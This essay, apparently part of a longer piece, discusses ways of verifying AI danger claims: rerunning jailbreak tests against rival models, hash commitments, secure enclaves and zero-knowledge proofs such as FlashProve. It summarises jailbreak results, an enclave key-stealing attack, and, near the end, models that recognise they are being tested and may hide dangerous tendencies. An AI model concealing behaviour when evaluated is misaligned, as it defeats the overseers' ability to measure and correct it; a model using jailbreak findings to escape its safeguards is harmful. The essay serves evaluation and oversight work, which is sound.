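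Time was also short. The IAEA had not finished its review when the inspectors left, and Blix had told the Council that the remaining tasks would take months. By then a large invasion force was waiting in the Gulf, and it could not stay there indefinitely.

The inspections did influence governments that had not made up their minds. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the inspectors' findings did not convince a majority of the Security Council that military force was necessary. But the American and British governments were prepared to act without the Council. An independent test of an AI danger would have the same weakness unless the officials in charge agreed beforehand to wait for the result.

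### Rerunning an AI test

In an independent replication, a neutral body reruns the test that triggered the alarm, both on the model alleged to be dangerous and on comparable models already available to the public.

Suppose somebody reports a jailbreak that makes a model write working exploits. The tester gives the same 200 tasks to the jailbroken model, the model with its safeguards working normally, and the strongest public rival. These invented results show how the comparison helps.

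| Accused model with jailbreak | Accused model without it | Best public rival | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 10% | The jailbreak unlocks a new danger |
| 60% | 5% | 58% | The jailbreak works, but the danger already exists elsewhere |
| 60% | 59% | 10% | The danger is new, but the safeguards were not stopping it anyway |
| 6% | 5% | 10% | The jailbreak does little |

With 200 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 10 percentage points, so scores of 60 and 58 percent are effectively a tie. With 30 tasks, it would be about 25 points, and the tester could easily miss a real difference. A comparison like this could have settled within days whether other models could do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do.

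The tester needs the exact version of the model, preferably both with and without its safeguards. The original testers have to hand over their full prompts, the tools they gave the model, the rule they used to score its answers and the number of attempts it had. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20, so the accused model would look far more dangerous after 20 attempts than an equally capable model would after one.

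Testing rivals' models can reveal the secret, because prompts to a commercial model pass through its developer's servers. A tester with classified prompts can download models whose weights are public and run them on a private machine. To test other models, the tester needs an arrangement with the developer, such as a copy of the model inside a government facility.

Government institutes have already run some comparisons of this kind. In September 2025, the US testing centre CAISI ran the same tests on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and several American models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model tested complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. CAISI was hardly neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to promote American AI. But DeepSeek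 publishes its models' weights, so anyone who doubted the figures could test the models themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done from start to finish. Within weeks, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack. Together, the results showed that the danger was new but soon no longer unique to Anthropic. Neither result shows what a jailbreak of Fable 5 could do, because that depends on safeguards as well as ability.

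In July 2025, the UK institute and its counterparts in several other countries also published a joint exercise on testing AI agents. They wanted to improve their methods, including the choice of settings, rather than rank models. Without such work, two honest testers can get different results and each suspect the other of bias.

### Committing to evidence with a hash

When a result can't be replicated, a secret document may be the only evidence. A cryptographic hash can at least stop the document's holder from changing it unnoticed. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, usually 64. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

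When the Commerce Department ordered the Fable 5 shutdown on 12 June, it could have put Amazon's report and the rest of its evidence into one file and published the file's hash, which would have revealed nothing about the contents. A court or committee that later received the file could then recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the file since June. In the Pentagon case, the government cited a memo by Anthropic's chief executive that the press had published only after the decision. A hash published on the day of the decision would have made it immediately clear that the memo was not part of the original evidence.

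If outsiders can guess what is in a file, they can hash each guess and see which one matches. A file containing only the name of one of six companies would take at most six tries. The holder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Selective disclosure is harder to prevent. An official could publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. A public register that numbers every hash would show that there were ten. For a set of tests, the holder could hash each result separately and then publish a hash of the list of hashes. Later, the holder could reveal one result and the hashes of the others, which would prove that the result was in the original set without disclosing the rest. But a hash cannot show that the file was true or complete when it was hashed, so it would not reveal whether officials had left out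 negative tests.

### Secure enclaves

A government with secret test questions and a company with a secret model may each refuse to hand over their material. They can still run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where a program can work on data that not even the computer's owner can read.

The two sides first agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only the score. The computer loads the program, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's hash, using a key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks that the hash matches the agreed program and then sends in its encrypted material. The program decrypts the questions and the model inside the enclave, runs the test, outputs the score and deletes everything else. A whole-number score between 0 and 100 reveals less than seven bits, so even a program with a hidden trick could not leak much of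 the model.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using harmless stand-ins for the secret model and questions. This was a sensible way to test the method, but an attacker had little reason to try to break it.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which steals keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access, so a company should not send its most valuable model to an enclave in a building that only the government controls, and the government should not send its secrets to one in a building that only the company controls.

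### Zero-knowledge proofs and nuclear warheads

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This is useful in arms control. A country that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads must convince inspectors that it is dismantling real ones, but it cannot show them how the warheads work.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains its solution with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

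1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in each pair hold the same large, random number of marbles.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the numbers match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags.

If each bag held 100 marbles and each of the last two buckets held 7,340, Bob counts 7,440 twice and can't tell how many came from the bags. Alice could cheat by preparing one unequal pair that hides a difference between the bags, but this works only if Bob leaves that pair until last, a 1 in 10 chance. If they run the whole procedure three times, her chance of cheating successfully every time falls to 1 in 1,000.

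For warheads, inspectors use neutrons instead of marbles. They fire a beam through the warhead, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. Those counts could reveal the design, so the owner loads each detector in advance with a number that should bring its total to the same figure as the others. For example, a detector that should record 500 neutrons behind a genuine warhead starts at 700, and another that should record 900 starts at 300, so both end at 1,200. Behind a genuine warhead every detector shows about the same total, which reveals nothing about the design. Behind a fake, some of the totals are wrong. The owner can't safely load detectors to suit a fake, because the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one they know is genuine.

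Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with blocks of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. They clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The fourth, in which they swapped one steel cube for an aluminium one, was harder to detect, and they suggested repeating the test in such cases.

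The method needs at least one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked from a deployed missile. Otherwise the owner could present ten identical fakes. Similarly, an AI company could prove that it had tested the same model ten times without proving that this was the model its customers use.

### A danger claim with a proof attached

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a real claim of danger. Its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much else. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimated that the attack would need about a twentieth as many physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) as earlier estimates. Google published the computing resources the attack would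 need and a proof that it had a design that needed no more than that, but kept the design secret.

Google's design stayed secret for two months. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) recounts that André Schrottenloher, a French researcher, worked out a similar design from Google's earlier papers. Before that, the security company Trail of Bits had found bugs in Google's proof software and used them to forge a proof of an attack that needed impossibly few computing resources. Google fixed the bugs, and Schrottenloher's design confirmed that its original claim was true. But for a few weeks, anyone who accepted a valid-looking proof was trusting faulty software.

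Craig Gidney, who designed Google's attack, no longer recommends this approach and would now publish openly. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

His objections are weaker for a danger that a developer can fix quickly. Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report in under three weeks, so a proof that kept a similar jailbreak secret for two months would have been sufficient. Two months of secrecy would help little with a fact that stays dangerous for years, such as a recipe for a pathogen.

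### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show which model wrote a reply. Anthropic calls this provable inference in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Inference is the process by which a trained model produces an answer. Evaluators have good reason to want such proof, because a company could send their questions to a safer model than the one its customers use.

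The provider first publishes a commitment, which acts as a fingerprint of the model's weights. It then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment can use the proof to check that those weights produced the reply, without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the one-time commitment took 39 minutes and that one high-end Nvidia chip then produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

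Proving a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, which is far too much for every conversation with a popular chatbot, but a danger test is much smaller. At these speeds, one chip could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 2.6 hours, and an outsider could check them in under five. A long hacking test that used 10 million tokens would take one chip about 25 hours to prove. These times would be longer for a larger model, but a company could divide the work among many chips.

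Attestable, another company working on this problem, announced a system in August that is limited to about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That is too short for many hacking tests. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes checks that need less computation but offer weaker guarantees.

FlashProve hides the company's weights but not the tester's questions, because the company's computers must read a question to answer it. A government with classified questions would still need an enclave or its own copy of the model. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its computer-checked security proofs and the software match exactly. Given Google's experience, an independent reviewer should check that they do before officials rely on FlashProve.

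A proof about the weights also does not cover any separate safeguards around the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if they share the same weights, this kind of proof could not distinguish them. To settle a dispute about a jailbreak, the proof would also have to cover the classifiers and the instructions Anthropic adds to each conversation.

### What a valid proof leaves open

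Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model received certain questions and gave certain answers. Somebody still has to judge whether the questions measure danger. A model might score 95 percent on a test of breaking into old, unpatched software but fail to break into a well-defended bank. If the test answers had leaked into its training data, the score would mean very little, even though the proof was valid.

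Models may also behave differently during tests. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous tendency, which would cause a miss. It may also treat a simulated attack as a harmless game and carry out steps it would refuse to take against a real hospital, which could cause a false alarm. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work and compare the model's behaviour with records of real use, but a capable model may still notice the difference.

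An enclave makes this problem worse if it outputs only a score, because nobody can read the conversations in which the model said it was being tested. The two sides could have the agreed program count such remarks and report the number with the score. Better still, they could let a few cleared reviewers read a random sample of the conversations.

Publishing the test questions would let many more people look for mistakes, but it could also help attackers. The tester could instead publish a hash of the full set and a few questions that exposed flaws developers have since fixed. The tester could then release more questions as developers fix the other flaws, and anyone could use the hash to check that they came from the original test.
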